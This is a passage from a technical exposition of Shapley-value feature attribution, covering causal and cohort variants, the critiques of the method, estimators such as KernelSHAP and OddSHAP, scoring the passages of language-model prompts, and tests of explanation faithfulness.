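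Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, achieved much the same result. The elastic net recovered more of the genes with interventional scores than the lasso, and fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist looking for genes may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits the scores to account for both the model and the dependencies among its inputs.

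### Using a causal diagram

Neither kind of draw takes account of why inputs are correlated. Raising someone's salary will probably increase their savings, but giving them savings won't raise their salary. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. When we set an input, the inputs it affects change accordingly, and its causes keep their usual distribution.

Suppose that a determines b in the two-input example. Setting a = 1 makes b = 1, so the score is 1. Setting b = 1 doesn't affect a, so the average score is 1/2. The causal Shapley values are 5/8 for a and 1/8 for b. If b determines a instead, they are 1/24 for a and 17/24 for b. The data are identical in both cases, so we need outside knowledge to choose which values to report. If another factor causes both inputs, setting one has no effect on the other, and the causal values equal the interventional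 ones.

Asymmetric Shapley values use the diagram to restrict the order in which inputs are introduced, so that causes always come before their effects. If a determines b and we use conditional draws, a gets the full 3/4 and b gets nothing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that this rule gives a cause no credit for joint effects that appear only after the inputs it affects have been introduced.

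Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the arrows instead of the inputs. An input's actual value can pass along one arrow while its other arrows still carry random values. The two-input example has three arrows, from a to b, from a to the score, and from b to the score. The arrow into b must come before the arrow out of it, which leaves three possible orders. On average, the arrow from a to b gets 7/18, the arrow from a to the score gets 13/36, and the arrow from b to the score gets zero. The total for a is again 3/4, but the split shows how much of it passes through b.

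Sun and colleagues' main example is less persuasive than it looks. The first input is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another random number between 0 and 1, and the score is the larger input. At (1, 2), DAG-SHAP credits the first input with 3/2 and the second with 1/2. Intervening on whole inputs credits them with 3/4 and 5/4, which Sun and colleagues call misleading because the second input gets part of its value from the first.

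However, the paper defines attribution relative to the average score, which is 1 here, but starts its calculation from a score of 0. Starting from 1, DAG-SHAP gives each input 1/2. This is sensible, since both random numbers are 1/2 above their averages and each raises the score by that amount. The equal split doesn't support the paper's claim that the first input deserves more credit.

### Using only observed cases

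Cohort Shapley defines w(S) as the average prediction among the people in the file who match the person being explained on every input in S. An input's credit is the change in this average when we also require a match on that input, averaged over all orders of adding the inputs. The method doesn't need invented combinations of inputs or access to the model.

Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They used records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. The five variables were race, gender, age group, number of earlier convictions and whether the charge was a felony. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but by this method race still raised the predicted risk for every Black defendant, by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and lowered it for every White defendant, by an average of 10.1 points.

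As in the Chicago police data, an input the model doesn't use gets credit because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. Mase and colleagues designed the method to do this, since a measure that always gives unused inputs zero could not detect redlining. The score shows that race carries information about the predictions, given the other four variables. They don't conclude whether COMPAS is fair, because including a missing variable could change the size of the effects or even their signs.

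The method also needs enough people who match. With many inputs, or with exact ages and incomes, the person in question soon becomes the only match. Mase and colleagues sorted ages into three groups and earlier convictions into five, so their scores also depend on where they drew the boundaries.

### An irrelevant input with the highest score

Choosing the right draws does not answer every objection, because some arise even when the inputs are independent. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical test of relevance. Under this test, an input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output. A set is minimal if no input can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee.

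Their example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. The zeros in x₂, x₃ and x₄ guarantee this output whatever x₁ is, and they are the only minimal set of inputs that does. x₁ is not in that set, so it is irrelevant to this prediction. Changing any one of the other three inputs to 1 would change the output to 1.

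To compute the Shapley values, let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is what keeping x₁ = 0 adds to the average output:

| Other inputs already kept | Average without x₁ | Average with x₁ | Added by x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has the same weight, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 11/64, or about 0.172. The other three inputs get about −0.120 each. The only irrelevant input, x₁, therefore has the largest absolute score.

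Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four binary inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one for at least one prediction. The problem is less frequent for single predictions, because a function is counted if this happens for any of its 16 possible combinations of input values. For example, an irrelevant input had the highest score in 1.9% of the functions but only 0.16% of the predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of binary inputs.

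One defence is that the signs differ. The input x₁ has a positive score because its value makes an output of 1 more likely, while the actual output is 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x₁ plays no part in either securing the output or changing it. They are right about this prediction, but the Shapley value also covers situations in which the other inputs are unknown, and there x₁ = 0 does make an output of 1 more likely. The score correctly describes what each value indicates about the output, but it is a poor guide to which entry to change. Unary QII is better for that purpose here because it gives x₁ zero and each of the others −1/2.

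*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proposes a different measure of importance that respects relevance. One can also keep the Shapley value and change only the value function. Let w(S) be 1 if the values in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example, only {x₂, x₃, x₄} and the full set have a value of 1, so x₂, x₃ and x₄ get 1/3 each and x₁ gets 0.

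This works for every classifier. If adding input i to S creates a guarantee, the enlarged set contains a minimal set that guarantees the output. An irrelevant input belongs to no minimal set, so if i were irrelevant, S would already contain that minimal set and guarantee the output without i. Adding an irrelevant input therefore never creates a guarantee, and its score is zero. A relevant input completes at least one minimal set, and adding it never removes a guarantee, so its score is positive.

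However, this value function brings back the weakness of interventional scores in a stricter form, because a guarantee has to hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including combinations that never occur. It also assigns no value to a set that determines the output in 99% of cases. If only the full set of inputs gives a guarantee, every input gets the same score, and the explanation contains no information about their relative importance.

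### Whether additivity suits explanation

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the Shapley value brings in mathematical properties that may not match what people expect from an explanation. They advise against using it except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues respond to their claim that the choice between two value functions is an irreconcilable problem. They consider each function meaningful in the right application.

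The objection to additivity is harder to dismiss. Consider the score x₁ × x₂, where the inputs are independent and both average zero. Keeping either input alone leaves the expected score at zero, so each gets half of the final score. At both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the score is 1 and each input gets 1/2. But a small increase in either input raises the score at (1, 1) and lowers it at (−1, −1). One number per input, added up, can't express this difference. A separate number for the pair would at least show that the whole effect is joint, though it would also be the same at both points.

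Additivity is more useful for comparing quantities. In the COMPAS data, Mase and colleagues found that for Black defendants, the average effect of race was +3.2 percentage points on the actual rate of reoffending and +6.7 points on the predicted rate. Because Shapley values are additive, the effect of race on the prediction error (outcome minus prediction) is 3.2 − 6.7 = −3.5 points, and the researchers can average it over any group of defendants.

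## Computing Shapley scores for many inputs and long prompts

The exact Shapley formula requires the value of every subset of the inputs, whichever value function we choose. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and 30 inputs have about 1.07 billion. With 1,000 inputs, such as the sentences of a long report, the number of subsets has 302 digits. Random replacements multiply the number of model runs, because each subset's value is then an average over many records. With 50 replacement records, 30 inputs require about 54 billion runs of the model.

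### Which models allow a shortcut

A program that can read the model can sometimes compute Shapley values without going through the subsets. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that for independent inputs, computing Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average score. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the average score. Subtracting their sum from f(x) therefore gives the average.

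A formula that Owen published in 1972 helps to explain the other direction. Suppose each input arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If input i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with chance t. Let Aᵢ(t) be the average score when i has its actual value and each other input has its actual value with chance t and a random one otherwise. Let Bᵢ(t) be the same average when i is random too. Then

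φᵢ = ∫₀¹ [Aᵢ(t) − Bᵢ(t)] dt.

In the two-input example at a = b = 1, the average of b² at time t is (1 + 2t)/3. Introducing a doubles the average score from (1 + 2t)/6 to (1 + 2t)/3, so the difference, (1 + 2t)/6, averages 1/3 over t. For b, the difference is (1 + t)/3, which averages 1/2. These are the Shapley values we found earlier by listing the orders, but this calculation uses only average scores.

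Shapley values are fast to compute for linear regressions and decision trees when the inputs are independent, because the average scores of these models are easy to compute. A linear regression's average score is its score at the average inputs. A decision tree's is the sum of its leaves' scores, each multiplied by the chance of reaching that leaf. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, computing Shapley values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no fast method is known. For logistic regression, this applies only when explaining the probability, because the log-odds are linear in the inputs and their Shapley values are easy to compute.

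Correlated inputs make Shapley scores harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that conditional scores can be intractable even for linear regression. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three value functions for several types of model. Fast exact methods exist for linear regression, single trees and ensembles that add up their trees' scores if absent inputs come from a fixed baseline or from independent draws. If absent inputs come from conditional draws on a data file, the problem is NP-hard for these models, so a fast exact method is very unlikely to exist.

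Shapley values are hard to compute for an ensemble whose trees vote on a class, under all three value functions. Additivity doesn't help because a majority vote is not a sum. Shapley values are also hard to compute for neural networks, even with a fixed baseline, where each subset needs only one run of the model. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that they are tractable for binarized networks, which restrict their internal values to two levels, if width and sparsity are fixed. Limiting the number of layers is not enough.

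All these results concern exact answers in the worst case. They leave room for approximations, which need only the ability to run the model.

### Sampling random orders

The most direct approximation is permutation sampling, which Castro, Gómez and Tejada described in 2009. For interventional scores, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the inputs and a random record from the data.
2. Run the model on that record.
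3. Go through the order, replacing each of the record's values with the applicant's. Run the model after each replacement and credit the change in the score to the input just replaced.
4. Repeat with new orders and records, and average each input's credits.

Each order requires running the model n + 1 times for n inputs. The credits from each order add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the record's score, so completeness holds exactly for the records drawn, even if there are only a few.

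The required number of orders depends on how much the credits vary. For a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, Datta and colleagues use the Hoeffding bound, under which

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples keep the error below ε with probability of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives about 18,450 samples. They used 37,000 in their experiments because they calculated with a looser form of the bound, which has ε² where the formula above has 2ε².

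However, the formula doesn't directly apply to Shapley values, because introducing an input can lower the score as well as raise it, so each credit lies between −1 and 1. Doubling the range quadruples the required number of sampled orders, to about 73,800. With 37,000 orders, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.014 for one Shapley value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 for all 13 inputs of the adult data at once requires about 125,000 orders.

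These are worst-case numbers. If an input's credits have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 400 orders are enough for an error of 0.01 with the same confidence. But halving the error still takes four times as many orders, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

The time for each run matters as much as the number of runs. In 2016, on a computer with an Intel i7 processor and 4 GB of memory, Datta and colleagues needed 6.85 seconds to compute one person's Shapley values for a logistic regression and 9.30 seconds for a forest. A kernel support vector machine took 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) because each run compares the input with many training examples.

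### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each run to estimate the effects of at most two inputs, the one just replaced and the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP in 2017, uses every run to estimate all of them. It evaluates a sample of subsets and fits the linear function

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the inputs i in S,

by minimising the weighted sum of (w(S) − g(S))². The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, and every other set has the weight

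1 / [ |S| × (n − |S|) × C(n, |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. As noted earlier, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if we include every subset. Charnes and colleagues proved this in 1988, long before anyone used the result to explain models.

In the two-input example, a adds 1/6 when introduced first, and b adds 1/3 when introduced first. These add up to 1/2, but the scores must add up to 5/6 to fit the full set exactly. The two single-input sets have equal weights, so the regression splits the missing 1/3 equally and returns 1/3 for a and 1/2 for b.

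The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. With ten inputs, a set of one input has 70 times the weight of a set of five. LeverageSHAP, a later variant, improves the choice of sets by sampling every size equally often.

KernelSHAP typically computes interventional scores, as Marzouk and colleagues point out, so it runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. It also runs the model more often than the sample count suggests, because "10,000 samples" usually means 10,000 subsets. If each subset's value is an average over 50 records, the model runs 500,000 times.

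### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, computes Shapley scores for decision trees without sampling subsets. Its interventional version is easiest to understand for one leaf and one replacement record.

Suppose a leaf adds 0.30 to the predicted risk of default if an applicant's income is below $30,000, their debts are above $10,000 and their credit history is shorter than two years. The applicant meets the first two conditions, and the replacement record meets only the third. Neither reaches the leaf, but a mixture of the two does if it takes its income and debts from the applicant and its credit history from the record.

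When we introduce the applicant's values one at a time, this mixture occurs only if income and debts both come before credit history, which happens in two of the six orders. In those orders, whichever of income and debts comes second gets +0.30 for reaching the leaf, and credit history then gets −0.30 for leaving it. Averaged over all six orders, income and debts get 0.05 each and credit history gets −0.10.

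A formula gives these shares for any number of conditions. The program adds them over the leaves and trees and averages over the replacement records, so the work grows with the size of the ensemble rather than with the number of subsets. The result is exact for the chosen records, but it explains only the ensemble's summed score, not a vote or a thresholded decision.

TreeSHAP does not compute conditional scores exactly. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample to the published algorithm and prove that computing exact conditional scores for a data file is #P-hard, so no correction could make the algorithm both exact and fast. A report that gives "TreeSHAP values" should therefore state which version produced them.

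### Why half of the value function cancels

For models other than trees, estimators have improved mainly by using a symmetry in the Shapley value. Let Sᶜ be the complement of S, the set of inputs outside it. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

w_odd(S) = [w(S) − w(Sᶜ)] / 2 and w_even(S) = [w(S) + w(Sᶜ)] / 2.

The odd part changes sign when we swap S with its complement, and the even part stays the same. For the two-input example, the parts are:

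| Inputs kept | Value | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | −5/12 | 7/12 |
| a | 1/3 | −1/12 | 5/12 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| a and b | 1 | 5/12 | 7/12 |

In the even part, input a adds −1/6 if it comes first and +1/6 if it comes second, so its average contribution is zero. In the odd part, it adds 1/3 either way, which is its whole Shapley value.

The same cancellation happens with any number of inputs. If P is the set of inputs before i in some order, then the inputs before i in the reverse order are those outside P ∪ {i}. Adding i in the first order changes the even part from w_even(P) to w_even(P ∪ {i}). Adding i in the reverse order changes it from w_even(P ∪ {i}) to w_even(P), because complementary sets have equal even parts. Every order has a reverse, so these changes cancel in pairs.

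This also explains why QII and SHAP give the same Shapley values but pair scores of opposite sign in the earlier two-input example. Their value functions have the same odd part, but their even parts are negatives of each other, up to a constant. The pair score depends only on the even part.

Researchers had known for years that evaluating each sampled set together with its complement improves the estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gave the first general explanation. With such pairs, the regression separates into one fit for the odd part of the function and another for the even part, so errors in fitting the even part can't affect the Shapley values.

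### OddSHAP

Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part, but in more detail than a linear function allows. It builds the fit from functions of the form

χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

one for each group of inputs T. The function equals 1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. If T has three members, S and its complement divide them into one odd number and one even number, so χ_T is odd. If T has two members, both numbers are odd or both are even, so χ_T is even and OddSHAP can ignore it.

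Even without the pairs, 101 inputs have 166,650 possible groups of three. OddSHAP therefore first fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled values and uses them to find the odd-sized groups with the largest effects. It then runs a weighted regression on the single inputs and the selected groups, with about one term for every ten samples. If there are fewer than ten samples per input, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble.

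The paper tests the estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 inputs, using 30 predictions from each. The table gives mean squared errors for five of the tasks, divided by LeverageSHAP's, with about 100 sets evaluated per input. RegressionMSR also fits a tree ensemble, but then uses the sampled values to correct the ensemble's errors.

| Task (number of inputs) | Sets evaluated | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
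|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 1,440 | 8.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Photographs (16) | 1,705 | 3.4 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Cancer data (30) | 2,281 | 3.4 | 1 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Health survey (79) | 5,864 | 5.6 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime data (101) | 11,126 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

With 10,000 sets, OddSHAP's squared error was at least 6 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's, and 62 times smaller on the cancer data. The typical error of a score was therefore at least about 2.4 times smaller, and about 8 times smaller on the cancer data. For the film reviews, 10,000 sets are more than half of the 16,384 possible sets, so that result is of little use for larger problems.

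OddSHAP came second to RegressionMSR only on the two tasks that explain neural networks. The other six explain tree ensembles, which probably suits a method that uses trees to find the important groups. A competing design that treats all interactions among five or more inputs as zero had about one seventh of OddSHAP's squared error on the cancer data, but 35 times its error on the film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to strong interactions among five or more inputs in the neural networks. The neural network tasks are therefore a better guide than the average rank when choosing an estimator for a language model.

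### Choosing the next set from the results so far

OddSHAP and its competitors choose which sets to evaluate without using earlier results, so they use as many runs on unimportant inputs as on important ones. ShaplEIG, an earlier method, chooses each set based on the previous values. It models the value function with a Gaussian process, in which two sets have similar values if they differ in few inputs, or only in inputs that matter little. It then evaluates the set with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values. ShaplEIG needs fewer evaluations, but the calculations between them can take hours or days.

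*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made this approach practical. It models only the odd part, so it chooses sets in complementary pairs and needs half as many data points for the same result. It refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. It also computes the integrals over t numerically. Because the integrands are polynomials, a limited number of points gives the exact answer, and far fewer can be enough. In a test with 1,024 inputs, using 8 points instead of the full 514 gave the same result to machine precision and cut the time for this part of the calculation from 12 minutes to 14 seconds.

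Rundel and colleagues compared the estimators on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 inputs, repeating each task 30 times and allowing 256 to 8,192 evaluations. Over the 14 tasks that covered the whole range, ShapleyOG had an average rank of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It reached the same accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. It was also 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG and, on average, about as accurate. On the crime data, the calculations between evaluations took 18 hours with ShaplEIG and less than a minute with ShapleyOG.

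Whether ShapleyOG's extra calculation is worthwhile depends on how long each evaluation takes. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when an evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but from 0.1 seconds upwards, ShapleyOG was more accurate on average for the same total time. Large language models are usually slow enough to favour ShapleyOG, but on the film reviews, the benchmark's language task, ShapleyOG's average rank was only 2.9 with 256 evaluations and 1.7 with 8,192.

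ShapleyOG also returns a distribution for the Shapley values instead of a single estimate of each. A reader can then see whether the ranking of two inputs could change with more evaluations.

### What determines the error

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of the existing estimators have the same structure. Each relies, openly or implicitly, on a surrogate h, a simple function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. To a first approximation, the estimate is the surrogate's Shapley value plus a correction from m sampled sets:

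φᵢ(h) + (1/m) × Σ γᵢ(S) × [w(S) − h(S)],

where γᵢ(S) is the weight of S in the Shapley formula divided by the chance of sampling it. The correction averages out to the right amount even if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate makes it noisy. If a better surrogate leaves gaps only a tenth as large, the same accuracy takes about a hundredth as many samples. Subtracting f(x) from each output, which reduced the noise in gradient estimates earlier, is a simple case of the same technique.

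For this class of estimators, only the surrogate and the sampling probabilities affect the main part of the error. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds once the number of samples exceeds the number of inputs by a factor that grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their estimator, EASE, learns a surrogate and the sampling probabilities from a first batch of samples, then computes the correction from a second batch. They report lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations.

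### Dividing a prompt into inputs

To explain a language model's answer, we first have to decide what counts as an input. A prompt of 10,000 tokens might contain 400 sentences from ten documents. If we treat each document as an input, there are only 1,024 subsets, so we can compute the Shapley values exactly. If we use tokens instead, adding them one at a time in a single random order takes 10,001 runs of the model.

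The choice of unit also affects what the scores can show. Document scores can identify the source of a claim, but they can't single out a word such as "not" that reverses it. Token scores can, but they spread a document's influence over thousands of small numbers. The sum of these numbers doesn't generally equal the Shapley value of the document scored as one unit, for the same reason that recording education twice changed its share. A practical compromise is to score the documents first and then the sentences within the most influential ones.

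Computing the scores also requires choosing whether to remove a piece of text by deleting it or by masking it with a placeholder. If a prompt contains "The drug is not safe", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the score compares a warning with a reassurance. Masking "not" instead compares the warning with an incomplete sentence whose meaning is open.

Masking suits models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in placeholders. Many models that generate text from left to right were not trained with placeholders, so the placeholder itself may affect their output. Deletion avoids that problem, but it shifts all later text to earlier positions and can leave a pronoun without the name it refers to. Deleting whole sentences or documents is usually safer than deleting single words.

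### Gradients for words

Gradient methods don't require removing tokens. A word can't change by a small amount, but a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the score has a slope for each number. Integrated gradients can therefore give each number a contribution, and a token's contribution is the sum of the contributions from its embedding. With 50 steps, this takes 50 forward and backward passes, however many tokens the prompt contains. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and the points along the path don't correspond to any real words.

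Attention weights take less computation than Shapley scores but can be a poor substitute for them. They record how strongly the model draws on each position in the text when it processes another. When Lu and colleagues traced the most influential paths through BERT, 75.4% of the steps went through skip connections, which copy a word's representation to the next layer, and only the rest went through attention. Attention weights also have no sign, so they didn't separate the words that supported the correct verb from those that counted against it.

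### The probability of an answer

An answer is a text, but attribution needs a number. A common choice is the log-probability of the answer that the model originally gave. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁, …, y_T, and x is the prompt, then

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

To test a passage, we remove it from the prompt, keep the answer fixed and compute the probability the model now gives to the same tokens. This takes one forward pass and avoids comparing differently worded answers. Because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and the Shapley value is additive, we can also explain each part of the answer separately. For the answer "Canberra, founded in 1913", one passage may account for the name and another for the year.

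The logarithm gives a lot of weight to unlikely answers. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.45 lowers the log-probability by 0.69, while a fall from 0.002 to 0.0002 lowers it by 2.30, although the second fall hardly affects what the model will write. The measure also depends on the answer's exact wording. Removing a passage may make "The capital is Canberra" more likely than "Canberra", which lowers the original answer's probability even though the model still names the same city. To find out why the model answered Canberra rather than Sydney, we can subtract Sydney's log-probability from Canberra's, as Lu and colleagues did with the scores of "is" and "are".

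### Finding the few passages that matter

Most sentences in a long prompt have little effect on any particular answer. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes advantage of this. It deletes random selections of passages, records the log-odds of the original answer, and fits a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the passages' scores. In favourable conditions, the number of model runs required for such a regression grows with the number of influential passages, but only logarithmically with the total number of passages.

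If each passage is deleted half the time, independently of the others, the coefficients fitted without the penalty approach the passages' Banzhaf indices. A passage's Banzhaf index is the average output with the passage minus the average output without it.

A single score per passage can't show how passages work together. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. In one prompt, one passage names the director and another gives the birthplace, so the model needs both. In a second prompt, two passages each state the full answer, so either is enough. If the value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each passage has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf index of 1/2 in both prompts. But deleting one passage makes the first answer wrong and leaves the second correct.

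The functions χ_T make the difference visible. For passages i and j, the two value functions are

both needed: (1 − χᵢ − χⱼ + χᵢⱼ) / 4

either enough: (3 − χᵢ − χⱼ − χᵢⱼ) / 4.

They differ in the constant and in the sign of the pair's coefficient. The pair's function is even, so OddSHAP correctly discards it when estimating Shapley values. But the discarded term is the useful one for determining whether an answer rests on one source or two.

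A prompt with 1,000 passages has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, but each value function above has only four nonzero coefficients. SPEX (Kang et al., 2025) searches directly for such a sparse set of coefficients. It removes passages in patterns based on error-correcting codes, so that it can identify the groups with large coefficients from the outputs.

ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues introduced later that year, instead fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs and extracts the large coefficients from the trees. OddSHAP uses it for this purpose. A tree can represent a pair of passages by splitting on one and then the other. But the fitting procedure chooses splits one at a time, so it may miss a pair if neither passage has a visible effect by itself.

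Shapley values taken directly from the fitted trees are less reliable. In Fumagalli and colleagues' test on film reviews, with 14 tokens and 1,440 evaluated sets, the trees' squared error was about five times LeverageSHAP's and eight times OddSHAP's. More evaluations may not remove this error, because a tree ensemble may not be able to match the language model exactly. For 1,000 passages and fewer than 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP would also return the trees' values. With so many passages and so few evaluations, it is better to find the few influential passages and delete them together to check the effect than to estimate a precise share for every passage.

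## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Deleting the most influential passages together and rerunning the model is also the simplest test of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does on the input being explained. A faithful explanation need not look sensible, since a network may recognise ships by the water around them. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare an explanation with the model's responses rather than with people's expectations. Completeness is too weak a test, because very different attributions can have the same total.

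### Removing and restoring inputs

Deletion and insertion curves test whether an attribution ranks the inputs correctly. Let Tₖ be the k inputs with the highest attributions. Let x[Tₖ] be the input that keeps only their values and x[−Tₖ] the input that loses only their values, with replacement values filling the gaps. The insertion curve plots f(x[Tₖ]) as k goes from 1 to n, and the deletion curve plots f(x[−Tₖ]). The area under each curve is its average height:

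insertion area = (1/n) × Σ f(x[Tₖ])

deletion area = (1/n) × Σ f(x[−Tₖ]).

A good ranking restores the score early and destroys it early, so it has a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

The result also depends on the replacement values. In the two-input example at a = b = 1, replacing either input with 0 brings the score to 0, so both rankings get the same curves. If the replacement value is 1/2, keeping only b gives a score of 0.5 and keeping only a gives 0.25, so the test favours ranking b first. Tests on images usually delete pixels by turning them black but insert them into a blurred copy of the image, according to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026).

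Other tests judge a selected set of inputs R, such as the five words with the highest attributions. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of these for text in 2020:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x[R])

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x[−R]).

Sufficiency should be low, because the selected words alone should support the prediction, and comprehensiveness should be high, because removing them should weaken it. The two can conflict, as the earlier prompts about a film director's birthplace show when R contains one of the two relevant passages. If either passage is enough to answer the question, both measures are 0, which is the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. If both passages are necessary, both measures are 1, which is the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

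Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers as well as their order. It treats the attributions φ as a prediction of how far the score will fall when we subtract a change I from the input, and averages the squared error over a chosen distribution of changes:

infidelity = E[(Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

The choice of changes largely determines which method has the lowest infidelity. In the two-input example, if I is a tiny step in one input, the gradient (1, 2) has almost no error. If I removes one input, the score falls by 1 whichever input it is, so the best attribution is (1, 1), the influence of each input against a baseline of zero. If I removes both inputs, every attribution that adds up to 1 has zero infidelity, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value. A method's infidelity is therefore a poor guide to its quality unless the distribution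 of changes is reported too.

### Three criteria with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation of the same prediction best. The model has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The model's score is 20 when all four are 1, and removing one input lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. For infidelity, each change removes a single input. For the other two criteria, R contains the two inputs with the highest attributions.

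| Attributions of inputs 1 to 4 | Two highest inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution matches the single removals exactly, but it doesn't show that inputs 3 and 4 substitute for each other. The score is 18 without input 3, 19 without input 4, and 1 without both. Restoring an input never lowers the score, so the example doesn't rely on an erratic model.

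Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form. The criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. The paper concludes that requiring faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show. A list of words may be meant to show that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and these need different tests. This distinction explains the reversals in the table well, because all three criteria measure their quantities exactly. Other tests may still be worse because they measure their own quantities badly.

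### Optimising an explanation for a test

If the insertion curve is accepted as the right criterion, one can search for the attribution with the largest area under it. Møller and colleagues do this by training a second network to produce attributions for a fixed image classifier. In each training step, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked parts of the image, and compare the classifier's output on those parts with its output on the whole image. They add random noise to the attributions before selecting the top k so that they can approximate a gradient for training. The trained network produces attributions for a new image in a single pass.

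Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM did better on average than existing methods in faithfulness, speed and robustness. Its high insertion score is weak evidence, because Ra-NEM was trained to maximise it. They therefore also used other tests, including the weight randomisation described below, which Ra-NEM passed.

Even the best possible ranking may not identify the best set of every size. Suppose one sentence restores 60% of a score alone, while two others restore 10% each alone and 100% together. The first sentence is the best single choice, but the best pair excludes it, so no ranking can give both the best sentence and the best pair. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one.

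### Retraining after removal

All the tests so far run the model on inputs that may be unlike its training data. A photograph covered with scattered black pixels can get a low score because it is unusual, even if the blacked-out pixels contained no evidence. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out this weakness of insertion and deletion tests. In the GEEX comparison, the ranking of methods also depended partly on what replaced the deleted pixels.

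Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining as a remedy. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for every image in the data set.
2. Remove the highest-ranked share of the pixels from each image.
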